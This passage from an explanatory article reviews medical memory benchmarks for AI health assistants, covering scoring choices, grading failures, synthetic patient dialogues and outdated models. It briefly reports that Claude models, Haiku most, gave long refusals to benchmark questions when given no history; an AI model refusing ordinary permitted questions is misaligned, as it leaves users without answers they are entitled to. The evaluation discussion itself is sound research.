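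Wang, Zhao and Zhao point out these weaknesses and recalculate T5 with macro-F1, a fairer measure that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, however many there are of each. Always saying "yes" scores only 0.48 on this measure. Embedding retrieval scored 0.74 and the full dialogue 0.70, while Mem0 scored 0.49 and the summary 0.48. So T5 does separate the methods, although plain accuracy doesn't show the difference. The broad order of the methods in the whole benchmark also stayed the same when the researchers left out T5, T8 and T9, and when they left out T3.

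T5 also shows why different values shouldn't automatically count as a contradiction. In one group of questions based on ordinary lab results, Sonnet scored 80% without any history and 7% with the full dialogue. The researchers say the extra lab results led it to report contradictions that weren't there. For Nora, this would be like treating potassium readings of 4.2 in March and 4.9 in June as a conflict, when both are correct for their dates.

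Automated marking can also make a model look worse than it is. The marking program couldn't identify an answer in about 6.5% of the 200,672 responses. Many of these were long refusals from Claude models that had received no history, and Haiku had the most. Haiku's overall accuracy of 8% without history is therefore probably too low, and its 63-point improvement with the full dialogue too large. In T4, which asks for a list of earlier findings, a 120-token limit cut short up to 88% of some models' answers, so the low scores there may partly reflect the limit.

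### Invented patients and older models

Language models wrote the conversations in both benchmarks, and they may write more neatly than patients do. Wang, Zhao and Zhao don't claim that their results apply to real clinical conversations. Real patients leave more gaps, repeat themselves more and contradict themselves less predictably. A memory system designed for tidy sessions could lose more accuracy with real patients than one that keeps the original text.

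The dialogues might also be easier for the model that wrote them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote most of ClinTraceBench's dialogues, scored no higher overall than Haiku when both had the full dialogue, so there is no sign of a large advantage.

Wang and colleagues list other limits of their benchmark. Their choice of diseases may favour those that are easier to simulate. The histories contain only text, while people also give health assistants photos of test reports and data from their watches. The benchmark also doesn't test whether users can inspect and correct what an assistant remembers. A patient who sees a drug she no longer takes listed in her profile might remove it before it affects any advice, so the benchmark could overstate how long some errors would last in a real product.

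It is also unclear whether the scores hold across languages. ClinTraceBench is only in English, and Zhang and colleagues tested MedGraph only in Chinese. None of the three central studies reports how the same memory system performs in two languages. Differences in how patients describe dates or refer to relatives could affect how well a system extracts facts and searches for them.

The models are also getting old. GPT-5.1 answered the questions in the main MedMemoryBench results and in the GPT setup of the MedGraph study. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the three studies, built memories but didn't answer questions. ClinTraceBench's models include GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The published percentages apply to these models and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of today's assistants.

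Newer models could also change which memory system scores highest. In the MedGraph study, replacing the smaller Qwen model with the two GPT models raised LightMem's average by 19.5 points and Mem0's by 13.9, but embedding retrieval's by only 5.7. LightMem and Mem0 use a language model to write their memories as well as to answer questions, so a better model can help them more.

A stronger answering model alone may help much less, since Mem0's lab-value scores in ClinTraceBench hardly changed when different models answered from the same stored facts.
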